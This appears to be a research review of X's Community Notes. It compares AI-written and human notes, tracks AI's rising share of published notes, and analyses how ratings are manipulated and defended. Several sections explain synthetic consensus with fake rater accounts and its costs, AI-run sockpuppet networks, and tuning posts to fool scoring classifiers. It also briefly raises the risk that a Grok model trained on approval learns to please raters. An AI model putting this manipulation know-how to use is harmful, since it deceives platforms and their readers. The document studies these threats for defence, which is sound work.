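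Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human notes more closely by looking at notes on the same posts. They built an AI writer that used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was warranted and to write it. From November 2025 to January 2026 it published 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. More than 42,000 raters judged the notes. The table gives the average share of "helpful" ratings per note, with raters grouped by their viewpoint factors.

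| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

AI notes did better than human notes in all three groups, although the advantage was smallest on the right. In Li and Bakker's statistical model, the advantage is about 10 points for raters at −0.5 on the viewpoint line, shrinks to almost nothing at +0.5, and becomes a disadvantage slightly further right. The average ratings were also well below the 0.9 that the simplified scoring formula requires for publication. With "somewhat helpful" counted as half, the two partisan groups together gave AI notes about 0.78 and human notes about 0.70.

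Despite their better ratings, a smaller share of the AI notes were published, with 13.1% becoming Helpful against 18.0% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing, because their AI writer could not see a post until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes, and having fewer ratings lowered their scores.

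They corrected for this in several ways. When they kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post and recalculated the scores, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. When they compared only notes written within an hour of each other, 21.6% of AI notes and 22.8% of human notes became Helpful, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though this comparison covered only 12% of the AI notes. When they compared the scores of notes on the same post, the AI note scored higher in 52% of all pairs, but in only 46% when each post counted equally. The evidence suggests that AI and human notes are about equally likely to be published, and that AI notes are rejected outright less often (1.1% against 4.1%).

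Raters more often credited AI notes with good sources and less often called them argumentative or biased, which helps explain the result. But they also marked AI notes as unnecessary more often (37% against 26%), in many cases because the AI writer had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, though Li and Bakker suggest that tools such as reverse image search could help. This weakness could matter because R Street found that AI writers accuse posts of containing manipulated media in 39% of their notes, three times as often as people do.

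### AI's share of published notes

In about a year, AI writers went from writing a small share of published notes to writing most of them. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* measures the share of notes written by AI, alone or with people, and Indicator also reported that eight bots were writing half of X's notes. Columbia Journalism Review published an analysis of the first eight AI accounts. In *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), written with Indicator's editors, DiResta identified who ran the busiest accounts.

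| Researchers | Period | Writers counted | Share of published notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | Late 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% a day |
| R Street Institute | Sept 2025–March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% |
| Miller and colleagues | June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% |
| DiResta | Sept 2026 | X's six accounts | 55% |

The last two rows leave out other AI writers, so the full AI share is slightly higher. X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of AI notes in September. Outsiders had known for months that a few bots dominated, but they did not learn that X ran them until its engineers published their paper and code. DiResta found that, counting deleted notes, about 9% of the six accounts' notes became Helpful. That rate is similar to those of other leading bots and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers, so better notes alone cannot explain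 X's lead.

### A bot for election rumours

DiResta also built her own AI note writer, which she describes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). It looks for note requests about US elections, gathers evidence and drafts corrections, using several models that check one another's work. She approves each note before it goes to raters.

Her first difficulty was finding facts. Closing times and voter identification rules are easy to confirm on official websites, but rumours usually concern something that has just happened, such as a video of a ballot worker doing something that looks strange. Only someone who knows the circumstances can explain it, and those people are busy on Election Day. When an official does respond, the answer may appear on a government website that blocks automated visitors or on a social platform that the bot cannot read without paying. DiResta describes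 the work as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". If the bot cannot read the official's answer, it has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information.

More research does not solve this, because at first there may be nothing to find. A program that searches too little can also mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that a claim is false. In *World's First AI Community Note*, the independent developer nathanpmyoung reported that an early bot tended to say events had not happened after seeing only a small sample of research.

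The second difficulty was winning agreement across groups. AI writers had submitted some of the failed notes on the Los Angeles vote count, and DiResta concludes that accuracy and neutral wording do not guarantee publication. AI can quickly write a note where none exists, but a note on a partisan rumour may still not win enough agreement to be published.

### Raters' time and human writers

Software can write notes far faster than volunteers can rate them. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful, and 54% of the undecided notes in June had fewer than that. Giving ten ratings to each of the 40,000 notes that the Community Writer submitted that month would take 400,000 ratings.

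Miller and colleagues reply that their program saves raters' time by skipping posts where a note is unlikely to succeed and deleting notes that are failing. It wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June but received 22% of the ratings. R Street similarly found that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each Helpful note, compared with 908 for people. DiResta reports that the share of notes waiting for more ratings has hardly changed in three years, so AI has not cleared the backlog but does not seem to have made it worse.

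The effect on human writers is harder to judge. Miller and colleagues call AI notes an addition to human ones. Among posts with a Helpful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. They infer that human contributors saw the AI note and found it good enough not to write another. But some of those people might have written a note if there had been no AI note, and the data cannot show which posts would otherwise have had a human note and which would have had none.

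A rough calculation suggests that notes from X's accounts replaced some from other writers. Miller and colleagues report that the number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, so every 100 notes became 186. If X's accounts wrote 55% of the 186, everyone else wrote about 84, down about a sixth from 100. The fall may have other causes, since the share of notes that X published was already declining before AI writers arrived. R Street found no drop in the number of notes that people proposed, but its data end in March 2026, when AI wrote only about one note in eight.

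Losing human writers would also hurt AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues found that human-written notes do well on fast-moving or culturally subtle subjects, and R Street points out that AI notes rely heavily on reporting by Reuters, the BBC and fact-checkers. The designers hope volunteers will stay because more of the notes they rate get published, but they have not tested this.

### Wording that both sides accept

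Optimizing a text for agreement could remove whatever people disagree about, including the most important facts. A correction of the Los Angeles rumour could state how many votes Pratt gained and that nobody took any from him. A blander version, explaining only that election websites sometimes update in stages, might offend fewer raters but would leave readers unsure whether the accusation was false.

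Some methods seek agreement by combining notes. Laprevotte describes Supernotes, a method by De and colleagues that uses a language model to merge the notes already proposed on a post and a second model to predict how helpful raters would find the result. If one note on a flood video gave the correct date, another had the best source and a third mocked the person who posted it, the merged note could keep the date and source and drop the mockery. The researchers tested Supernotes on recruited participants, not on X. X's Collaborative Notes, the subject of *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), start with a single AI draft that human contributors then rate.

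Li and Bakker's data are somewhat reassuring about blandness. Raters complained of missing key points about equally often for AI notes (38%) and human ones (39%), and they called similar shares incorrect (24% and 23%). But these are raters' opinions, and people may not notice what a smoothly worded note leaves out. Li and Bakker's AI writer followed written instructions, whereas X has trained one of its Grok models on raters' past approval, so X's model is at greater risk of learning to please raters. Li and Bakker found that the AI notes' sources had slightly better reputations, but neither study has independently checked its notes for accuracy.

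### One company as the main writer

Twitter created Community Notes partly so that the company would not decide what counted as misinformation. DiResta argues that X has regained much of that power by writing most of the published notes itself. Raters can reject a note, but they can choose only among proposed notes. For the 42% of noted posts with no human alternative, raters usually choose between an AI note, most often X's, and no note.

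Scale also helps X keep its position. Outside developers must pay for access to X's posts, a common source of context, and for the computing needed to draft notes in bulk. X's engineers can search the posts for free. Writers with strong records receive larger quotas, bigger feeds and live ratings, which help them write more. In September, X's accounts were first on 90% of the posts that another AI writer also covered. X sets the admission tests and quotas. Its terms also forbid developers from using its content to train a large general-purpose model, so rivals may not be able to copy the extra training that Grok received.

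Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer gets its posts and submits its notes through the public interface, under the same admission rules and quotas as everyone else. They have released its code and prompts, and the scoring formula and ratings remain public. Outsiders can therefore check whether X's notes passed by the normal rules, which they could not do if the company attached its own labels. However, the six accounts rely on the same Grok models, so they can still share errors, and the release as described includes instructions and smaller models but not the trained Grok models. The engineers say they are working on a forum for comparing AI writers directly, which could show whether an independent writer does better with the same posts and budget.

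## How agreement scores are manipulated, and the defences

Raters decide whether readers see a Community Note, whether a person or a program wrote it, so anyone who wants a note to appear or disappear has a reason to manipulate the ratings. On a site that only counts votes, a few hundred fake accounts can win by voting the same way. This mostly fails against a bridging score, because the model attributes one-sided support to the raters' viewpoint.

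X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the line, according to Selvam and colleagues. In his reconstruction, Laprevotte found a few published notes with fewer than three ratings of any kind from one side, so either the rule has exceptions or his estimates of some raters' positions differ from X's.

These protections make it hard to promote a note with one-sided support, but they don't stop one side from blocking a note that everyone else likes.

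### Blocking a note

In the simplified formula, a note needs 36 helpful ratings, plus nine more for each "not helpful" rating, so one hostile rater raises the requirement to 45 and five raise it to 81. If a published note has exactly 36 helpful ratings, one hostile rating lowers its score to about 0.38, and X withdraws notes that fall below 0.39.

Indicator found that a group of five accounts tried to remove Community Notes during the 2024 British election from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. The group rated 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets unhelpful. It also posted notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. Indicator describes the operation as possibly the first documented case of systematic political manipulation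 of Community Notes. It is unclear who was behind it.

The identical wording is good evidence that the accounts worked together, but the evidence that they succeeded is weaker. More notes than usual disappeared from the 84 tweets, but a party leader's posts also attract honest opposition, and notes often disappear without any campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later lose Helpful status. Some of the notes may also have deserved to disappear, since Indicator found that the group's arguments were not always wrong.

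Other campaigns are organised openly. The Telegram channel that asked its followers to vote down the note about Jacqueline Kennedy's recording had more than 160,000 subscribers. Columbia Journalism Review reports at least twenty other instances in which that channel, or another called The General, urged subscribers to vote down other notes.

Real ratings cannot show how much damage such campaigns could do, because nobody knows which raters are honest. Truong, Wu and colleagues therefore simulated the raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). They created 20,000 notes, each with a set true helpfulness and political slant, and 10,750 raters, who cast 1.8 million ratings in a pattern copied from X. They then ran X's published code on these ratings and compared its decisions with the true values.

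Even when all raters were honest, the code withheld at least 30% of the notes that deserved publication. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, it withheld 1.3%, so missing ratings probably caused most of the loss.

Truong and colleagues then made some raters hostile. These raters rated notes honestly unless a note deserved publication, in which case they rated it as if it were bad. When about 12% of raters did this every time, the code published none of the deserving notes. When hostile raters did it only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to have the same effect.

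The breakdown happened because X's filter for bad raters stopped working. The filter discards the ratings of anyone whose past ratings match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. It caught most hostile raters while they made up less than about 10% of raters. Above 12%, they swayed so many verdicts that their ratings matched often enough to pass the filter.

Hostile raters can also attack only one side's notes. In the simulation, it took about 20% of raters to block all the deserving notes on the targeted side. The published share of that side's notes fell from about 20% to 1%, while the other side's rose slightly. An outsider might think the targeted side had stopped writing good notes. The attack needed fewer people when honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side. Depending on those conditions, 5% to 19% of raters could block nine in ten of the targeted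 notes.

These percentages refer to all raters. About 605,000 people are active on Community Notes in a typical month, so a new group would need about 32,000 accounts to make up 5% of the total. The simulation models the capture of a whole system, whereas the British case involved a handful of accounts and particular notes. Counting accounts may also understate the risk. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small minority of users casts a disproportionate share of the ratings, so a small but very active hostile group could have the effect of a larger one.

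### Feigning agreement

To publish a bad note, a group needs apparent support from both sides. Selvam and colleagues showed in simulations that a group can fake that support, and they call the result synthetic consensus.

Agreement scores can be manipulated because the model infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings. An account that has rated like a conservative counts as a conservative, whoever runs it. A group that controls accounts with rating histories at opposite ends of the viewpoint scale can therefore make its own support for a note look like agreement between opponents.

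Selvam and colleagues tested this offline on X's published data. They simulated 100 accounts, each aiming for a different position on the line. After 100 ratings each, the accounts were spread from about −0.4 to 0.4, a range that includes many real raters. They then calculated the fewest extra ratings that would lift each recent note over the 0.40 threshold. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

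| Notes with a score below | Fake raters between −0.4 and 0.4 | Fake raters between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated Not Helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (everything under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline figure, 10.7% of below-median notes, assumes fake raters at more extreme positions than the simulated accounts reached. Within the range those accounts reached, the figure is 7.0%.

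The third row matters more than the last because it covers notes that had received a lukewarm response. The last row looks the most alarming, but many notes just below the threshold are good ones that lack ratings, and a few more honest ratings would have published them too. A group this small could not publish notes that raters had clearly rejected.

The estimates could be too high or too low. The researchers' search method may overstate the number of ratings needed, but the calculation also leaves out other people's reactions. On X, a newly displayed note attracts more ratings, and honest contributors might vote it down again. The study also tested only the core formula, without X's other safeguards.

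Selvam and colleagues estimate that lifting one note costs $30.50. That covers ten accounts with a verified phone number, at $3 a month each, and 50 cents for the time to cast ten ratings. A group could spread the cost over many notes by reusing the accounts, although this would make the accounts easier to detect.

In response, X now also calculates each note's score using only ratings it requested, for example by sending contributors a notification. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, including unrequested ones, X doesn't publish the note. If X asks 1% of contributors to rate a note, a group needs about 1,000 accounts for ten of them to be asked, which raises the monthly cost from about $30 to about $3,000.

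### Writing to suit the score

A writer can also manipulate the score without tampering with the ratings, by writing a post to suit whatever the score rewards. This concern is based on how the scores work rather than on an experiment.

A classifier that scores tone is the easiest to manipulate. Under the formula that subtracts penalties for toxic and divisive language, the mother's angry post about her son's school scored 0.15 and the school board's polite notice scored 0.27. Suppose someone who runs a page for advertising income wants parents to be furious with the board. Their first draft, "These crooks sold our children's school," gets 0.10 for bridging qualities, 0.50 for divisive rhetoric and 0.40 for toxicity, for an overall score of −0.35. An AI rewrites it as "I respect everyone on the board, and I know this is hard. Can anyone help me understand why they met the developer before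 the vote?" With invented scores of 0.60, 0.08 and 0.02 on the same three measures, the new version gets 0.55 and outranks both the mother's post and the notice.

The rewritten post still insinuates corruption and may leave readers just as angry. A writer who can query the classifier could test a hundred versions before posting one. The mother is unlikely to do that, so a tone score can favour professionals over people with a real grievance.

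A model that predicts approval from both parties would probably be harder to manipulate with polite wording alone, but it can miss misleading posts that anger both parties. For example, a post might link to a true report of a charity director's large bonus, with a caption that leaves out that she gave the money back. Republicans and Democrats might both value the post, and a model simulating them would not mark it down. The writer could also test the post on a similar model before publishing it.

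Two pieces of evidence suggest that writing to suit a score is feasible. X's own AI writer drafts several notes and submits the ones its models predict raters will like, although its purpose is to write good notes. Selvam and colleagues also trained a small model to predict a note's score from its text, without the post it was attached to or the pages it linked to. The predictions were moderately accurate, so wording and subject carry a lot of information about how raters will respond. This doesn't show that rewording a bad note would raise its score, because good notes may read differently from bad ones.

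Votes from real people offer more protection than predictions do. A resident of the town may know that the meeting with the developer was public and routine, while a classifier has only the text. Looking for suspicious accounts doesn't help against a writer who tunes a post to the scoring model, because that takes only one account. A platform could keep its model private and change it often, or ask people from both sides to rate a random sample of the posts the model ranks highest, which would show whether it scores those posts higher than readers do.

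### What AI-run accounts change

Because X lets only people rate notes, an AI-run account would have to pass as a person to rate them. The Oversight Board expects the risk from coordinated networks to grow as AI makes them easier to create and operate. It warned that notes could become "a vector for manipulation rather than a safeguard against it", and recommended that Meta leave countries with a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks out of the notes programme until data show that its defences work.

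If AI did all the rating, the cost of faking agreement with ten accounts would fall from about $80 to about $30. Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at $30.50, of which labour is only 50 cents, but they leave out the ratings that give each account its false history. The simulated accounts cast 100 ratings each. At the same five cents a rating, ten accounts would need another $50 of labour, which is more than their phone plans cost.

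The saving matters more on a larger scale. Phone plans for 32,000 accounts, equal to 5% of X's contributors, would cost about $95,000 a month. A government could afford that, but until recently it would also have needed a large staff to run the accounts convincingly. AI could replace most of that staff.

AI could also make the accounts harder to recognize. The British group gave itself away partly by posting the same text from different accounts. A language model can word every note differently, and software can give each account its own interests and active hours. The accounts would still have to rate the same target notes in the same way, so that pattern is the most reliable remaining sign of coordination. Community Notes systems have no public API for submitting ratings, but an AI agent that can operate a browser might get around this.

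### Finding raters who act together

X has been looking for such patterns for some time. BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (May 2025) reported that it had extended its detection of suspicious activity. The update added checks for signs of coordination between a note's writer and its raters. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that when its software finds anomalous correlations between contributors, it "automatically prevents those ratings from contributing to notes achieving helpful status".

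Selvam and colleagues describe two checks. In one, X drops suspicious ratings or recalculates scores without them to see which notes change most. In the other, X recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low needs more ratings. Both work best against a group that reuses its accounts, because each new target adds to the evidence of coordination. A group that acts once on a single note leaves much less evidence. Real people with the same politics also rate many of the same notes in the same way, so a detector strict enough to catch every group would discard some honest ratings.

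X's safeguards are much better suited to stopping false agreement than suppression. The sampled score, the minimum of four helpful ratings from each side and the check on very active raters can all hold a note back, but none can restore a note that hostile raters have blocked. Dropping coordinated ratings could help against both false agreement and suppression. The imbalance fits X's long-standing view that publishing a bad note is worse than missing a good one, but it leaves X less protected against the British group's tactic.

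Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of notes published on one side, because their simulated attacks caused one. The platform would need an independent way to tell which notes belong to which side, because the model's estimates of slant become less accurate during an attack.

Secrecy is another possible defence. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, which lets an attacker estimate the position of every rater and note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that preparing that data for a prediction model costs at most $20. But the same openness let them find the weakness and let outsiders study hostile raters. A group that suppressed notes on Facebook would be much harder for outsiders to find, because Meta's system is closed.

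### Weighting raters by quality or by stability

The reliability score that Goyal and colleagues propose for each rater enters the scoring formula as a weight:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + (rater weight × note intercept) + (rater factor × note factor).

The software learns the weights along with the other numbers. Each rater's weight starts at 1. It stays near 1 or rises if their ratings, after subtracting leniency and viewpoint, tend to be higher for notes with high intercepts, and falls towards 0 if those adjusted ratings are unrelated to the intercepts. In the earlier example of the note with five hostile ratings, halving those raters' weight would cut the number of helpful ratings the note needs from 81 to about 54.

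Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. The median rater's weight was 1.01, and the lowest 1% of raters had weights of 0.48 or less. The differences between raters were consistent. When the researchers split each person's ratings at random and measured quality in each half, the two measurements correlated at 0.41 overall and 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings. The new model also needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, which could speed up publication. But they measured accuracy against each model's own later estimates, so a model that quickly converged on a wrong answer would also score well.

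They then tested two kinds of attack. In the first, they replaced the ratings of 1,000 to 100,000 active raters with partisan, random or always-helpful ones. These raters' average weight fell to roughly half that of honest raters. In the second, 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters with established records marked down well-rated notes from the other side. The new model reduced the average squared movement of the targeted scores by 8–39%, depending on group size. The typical movement (the square root of that average) was only 4–22% smaller.

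The second test is closer to a real campaign because the attackers had ordinary records apart from the notes they targeted. The modest result points to the method's main weakness. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could earn a high weight by rating honestly and then use it on a few notes that matter to them. They suggest giving recent behaviour more influence.

A system that rewards agreement can also discourage honest dissent. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule from September 2022 under which contributors earn the right to write notes by casting ratings that match the notes' final status. In the following months, the share of raters on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after the change, the correlation between their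 ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority-side raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

The researchers interpret this as people anticipating the majority's verdict. That is plausible, but Twitter also opened notes to the whole US public that October and relaxed its definition of "helpful" around the same time. Comparing long-standing users reduces the influence of newcomers, but it cannot separate the rule's effect from those of the other changes.

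Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings deviate from the model's predictions by a small, steady amount. A rater who consistently rejects notes that most people like would then keep full influence. When they used these weights to predict the following week's ratings, the median error fell by 28% and the average error by 6%.

Goyal and colleagues object that the most predictable raters are often the most partisan. If someone always votes with their side, their viewpoint predicts nearly all of their ratings, so the model gives them more weight. An account that marks everything helpful also gains weight because its ratings are predictable. In their data, weights based on predictability rose sharply towards the extremes of the viewpoint scale, while their own quality weights were almost unrelated to how extreme a rater was (a correlation of −0.075).

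The objection is strong if the aim is to resist manipulation, because a fake account can be as consistent as its operator likes. Predicting ratings more accurately also doesn't show that the resulting scores are harder to manipulate. Quality weights also share a problem with X's filter, since both judge raters against scores that those raters help to set. In a simulation where half of the raters were bad, Goyal and colleagues' weights ranked a good rater above a bad one 97% of the time. The bad raters were a mix of partisans, random voters and people who always gave the same answer. Truong and colleagues' hostile raters all pushed deserving notes down, which let them change the verdicts that X's filter relied on while making up only 12% of raters.

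### Sampled raters and proof of personhood

With random sampling, a platform does not have to decide who is trustworthy. Sampling limits a group's influence on any note to roughly the group's share of all contributors, if honest and hostile accounts are equally likely to respond. If X relied on sampled ratings alone, the British group's tactic would rarely have worked, because five accounts among 605,000 would almost never be asked about the note they wanted to remove.

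X uses the sample only as an extra check, because relying on it alone would discard most ratings, and many notes already have too few. It could also use the sample to reconsider a note that gets much better ratings from the people X asked than from those who sought the note out. This would give some protection against suppression, but would let through a few more bad notes. Sampling can't help once hostile accounts make up a large share of the population, because they then make up the same share of the sample.

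Keeping that share low requires some control over who can open an account. The phone number that X requires is weak proof that an account belongs to a distinct person, since anyone can buy several numbers. Stricter checks would raise the price of each fake account, but Selvam and colleagues point out that such checks would also exclude legitimate contributors. People who criticize their government may have good reason not to give a platform their identity documents.

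Proof of personhood would also not stop real people from acting together. The subscribers who voted down a note at a Telegram channel's request could all have passed an identity check. Proof of personhood is mainly useful for making random sampling reliable, because a random sample of accounts represents the contributors only if no one person owns thousands of them.

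## Posts that are fabricated from start to finish

A fabricated post can get a high bridging score even if every rater is a distinct person who votes honestly. Approval from both sides is evidence that a post is true only if some of the raters know something about the event that they did not learn from the post.

Adding raters helps only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each person who watches a fake video has a 30% chance of believing it. If ten raters err for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten believe it is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. But if they all look for the same flaw, such as lips that move out of time with the voice, and 30% of fakes lack that flaw, the chance that they all believe it is 30%, no matter how many raters there are.

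Drawing raters from opposed groups helps guard against wishful thinking, because opponents seldom want to believe the same partisan story. But both sides watch the same clip, and both may believe it if nothing in it looks wrong. A Community Note can do better than a vote on the post because its writer can cite outside evidence, such as a fire service's statement, that raters can check.

### Three clips in a feed and in a notes system

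The clips and numbers below are invented. The note scores come from the simplified Community Notes formula for a note with many ratings from each side, and a note needs a score of 0.40 to appear.

| Clip | Approval in A and B | Lower rate | Proposed note | Note rated helpful in A and B | Note score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake: a Group A councillor insults Group B's voters | 5%, 62% | 5% | "AI-generated. She was abroad that day." | 98%, 50% | 0.24 |
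| Fake: a firefighter carries a child out of a flood | 88%, 85% | 85% | "AI-generated. No such rescue took place." | 94%, 92% | 0.43 |
| Genuine: a Group B official shoves a poll worker | 75%, 10% | 10% | "AI-generated." (This note is false.) | 10%, 90% | 0.00 |

A bridging feed puts the rescue video first and pushes both the fake insult and the genuine footage far down. Of the two, only the insult should rank low, but the score can barely distinguish them. Group A's voters dislike the insult because it slanders their councillor, and Group B's voters dislike the footage because it embarrasses their official.

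In a notes system, a lack of agreement has the opposite effect on the fake insult. Half of Group B defends the clip, so the correction is not shown and the clip keeps its engagement-based ranking. The false note about the poll worker is not shown either, so the genuine footage is not mislabeled. But X does not display notes arguing that a post needs no note, so a viewer who doubts the footage gets no confirmation that it is real.

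The rescue video is the one fake that a note could correct, since hardly anyone has a reason to defend it. But someone must first suspect that it is fake. At a score of 0.43, the note would also need about 120 ratings to overcome the formula's pull towards zero, and volunteers may not bother to rate a note on a video that seems harmless.

A platform with both systems would therefore cover some of the gaps in each. The feed would hold back the fake insult, and a note might eventually flag the rescue video, but the genuine footage would still rank low.

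### Real cases of each kind

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a realistic fake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appears to excuse rape by refugees. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the councillor reported the video, but Meta's systems never sent it to a human reviewer. The video and the album it belonged to had drawn more than 5,000 views. That is a small audience, but local politicians rarely have the staff to respond to a fake.

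A gentler fake appeared in January 2026 during the Walk for Peace, a real march by Buddhist monks across the southern United States. A Facebook page posted a video of an AI-generated monk who described the hardship of the walk and asked for "warmth, love and prayers". The post linked to paid subscriptions on a Patreon page, which called the project unofficial and fictional and said that money left over after costs might go to events like the march. Three people reported the video as a scam.

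In *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up an AI-generated video of a monk asking for kindness, but found that it should have carried an AI label. A minority wanted it removed because viewers had to click through to the page's profile or Patreon to learn that the monk was not real. Nobody ranked this video by cross-group approval, but a bridging score would probably lift a request for kindness, whether the score counted votes or rated the tone of the words.

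False accusations of fakery are harder to count. The Oversight Board's March 2026 decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, describes how people passed off AI-generated material as real and dismissed authentic recordings as fabricated during that year's crises in Iran and Venezuela. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a person caught on camera can deny a real recording, a benefit lawyers call the liar's dividend.

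A fake can also depict something that did happen. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of a strike on Tehran's Evin Prison. Israel had attacked the prison, but forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated. A rater who checked only whether the attack took place would have approved the video.

### How noted fakes spread on X

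Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, provide the best available test of how raters handle such material. They collected notes that called X posts misleading, kept those that mentioned an image or video, and retrieved the posts. The resulting collection, CONVEX, pairs 66,135 notes with image posts and 86,131 with video posts. The researchers then sorted the media into three kinds, using keywords in the notes and a model that could read both text and images:

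- miscaptioned media, which are authentic but presented in a false context, such as an old flood described as today's;
- edited media, which someone has digitally altered;
- AI-generated media.

When they checked 600 of the pairs by hand, they agreed with the automatic labels 87–95% of the time, depending on the category.

| Media | Share of pairs | Presence among viral posts | Hours to first note | Posts where a note reached a verdict | Verdicts that were Helpful |
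|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned images | 60.2% | 0.91 | 9.4 | 28.4% | 66.8% |
| Edited images | 23.3% | 1.02 | 8.5 | 30.4% | 70.5% |
| AI-generated images | 16.3% | 1.56 | 11.7 | 30.5% | 69.4% |
| Miscaptioned videos | 75.6% | 0.97 | 9.1 | 29.5% | 71.1% |
| Edited videos | 9.3% | 1.13 | 9.8 | 29.9% | 71.2% |
| AI-generated videos | 12.8% | 1.25 | 11.3 | 36.2% | 81.4% |

The column on viral posts divides each kind's share of the most popular 1% of posts in a month by its share of all posts in the collection. A value of 1 means the kind is as common among viral posts as it is overall. AI-generated images score 1.56, so if they made up 16% of the images in a month, they would make up about 25% of the viral ones.

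That result rests on only about 20 viral image posts a month, and the researchers did not adjust for subject or account size. When Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for such factors in their own collection of noted posts, the advantage of AI posts shrank. The figure of 1.56 is therefore less reliable than the broader conclusion that AI fakes spread somewhat better than other noted posts.

Chrysidis and colleagues also found that AI-generated posts collected many likes relative to their reposts and replies, while miscaptioned posts drew more reposts and replies. This fits the idea that people enjoy AI fakes and scroll past them, but argue about miscaptioned footage. It also suggests that feeds treating likes as votes are vulnerable to these fakes. But CONVEX does not record whether the likes came from one side or both, so it cannot show whether the fakes would do well on a bridging score.

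Half of AI-generated videos went more than 11 hours before anyone proposed a note, about two hours longer than miscaptioned videos. Most reposts happen in a post's first hours, so most AI fakes have probably done much of their spreading before raters have a note to judge.

### Why raters agree once someone objects

Raters reach a verdict more often on notes about AI-generated videos than on notes about miscaptioned ones. The last column of the table gives Helpful verdicts as a share of notes that reached any verdict. The paper calls it the share of all notes, but that is impossible because only about three posts in ten have a note with a verdict. Multiplying the last two columns gives the rough chance that a post ends up with a Helpful note, which is 29% for AI-generated videos and 21% for miscaptioned ones. The chances are almost the same for images, at 21% for AI-generated and 19% for miscaptioned.

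According to the paper's abstract, AI-generated content reaches consensus "more quickly once flagged". This refers to the number of notes needed, not elapsed time. AI-generated videos needed an average of 1.26 notes before one reached a verdict, compared with 1.41 for miscaptioned videos.

Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI-generated media contain visible flaws that people can point to, and that detection tools give raters a common basis for judgment. Raters of a note on an AI-generated clip also have a narrower question to answer, mainly whether a machine made it. When a clip is real but miscaptioned, raters must agree on where it came from and whether the caption misrepresents it, which leaves more room for political disagreement.

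Subject matter may also explain some of the difference. Misleading AI posts are more often entertainment than other misleading posts are, and raters seldom agree about elections, so a collection with more entertainment would produce more agreement whether or not the images were AI-generated. CONVEX does not compare AI-generated and miscaptioned posts on the same subject.

The largest gap in the evidence is that CONVEX contains only fakes that somebody spotted. A video of a fake rescue that fooled every viewer would have no note, so it would not be in the data. The rate of agreement therefore measures how raters treat detectable fakes, and it could stay high while a growing share of fakes went unnoticed.

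The tools that help raters agree may also lead them to the same wrong answer. More than half of the notes on AI-generated media mention AI explicitly, and some cite a chatbot's analysis as proof. Grok accounts for 47% of mentions of specific AI systems in the image collection. If raters on both sides accept a note because Grok classified a picture as synthetic, their agreement depends on one source.

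### Detectors

Grok does not reliably identify AI-generated images. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialized detectors and three general models that can read images on about 21,700 images from X. Half of the images were AI-generated, and half were authentic but miscaptioned. Grok 4.1 Fast recognized 52% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 21% of the authentic ones. GPT-5-mini had the best overall accuracy, at 70%, recognizing 55% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagging 15% of the authentic ones.

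False alarms are more serious on a platform, where real images would far outnumber fake ones. If 100 images in 1,000 are AI-generated, GPT-5-mini would correctly flag 55 of them and wrongly flag about 135 of the 900 authentic ones, so about seven in ten flags would be wrong.

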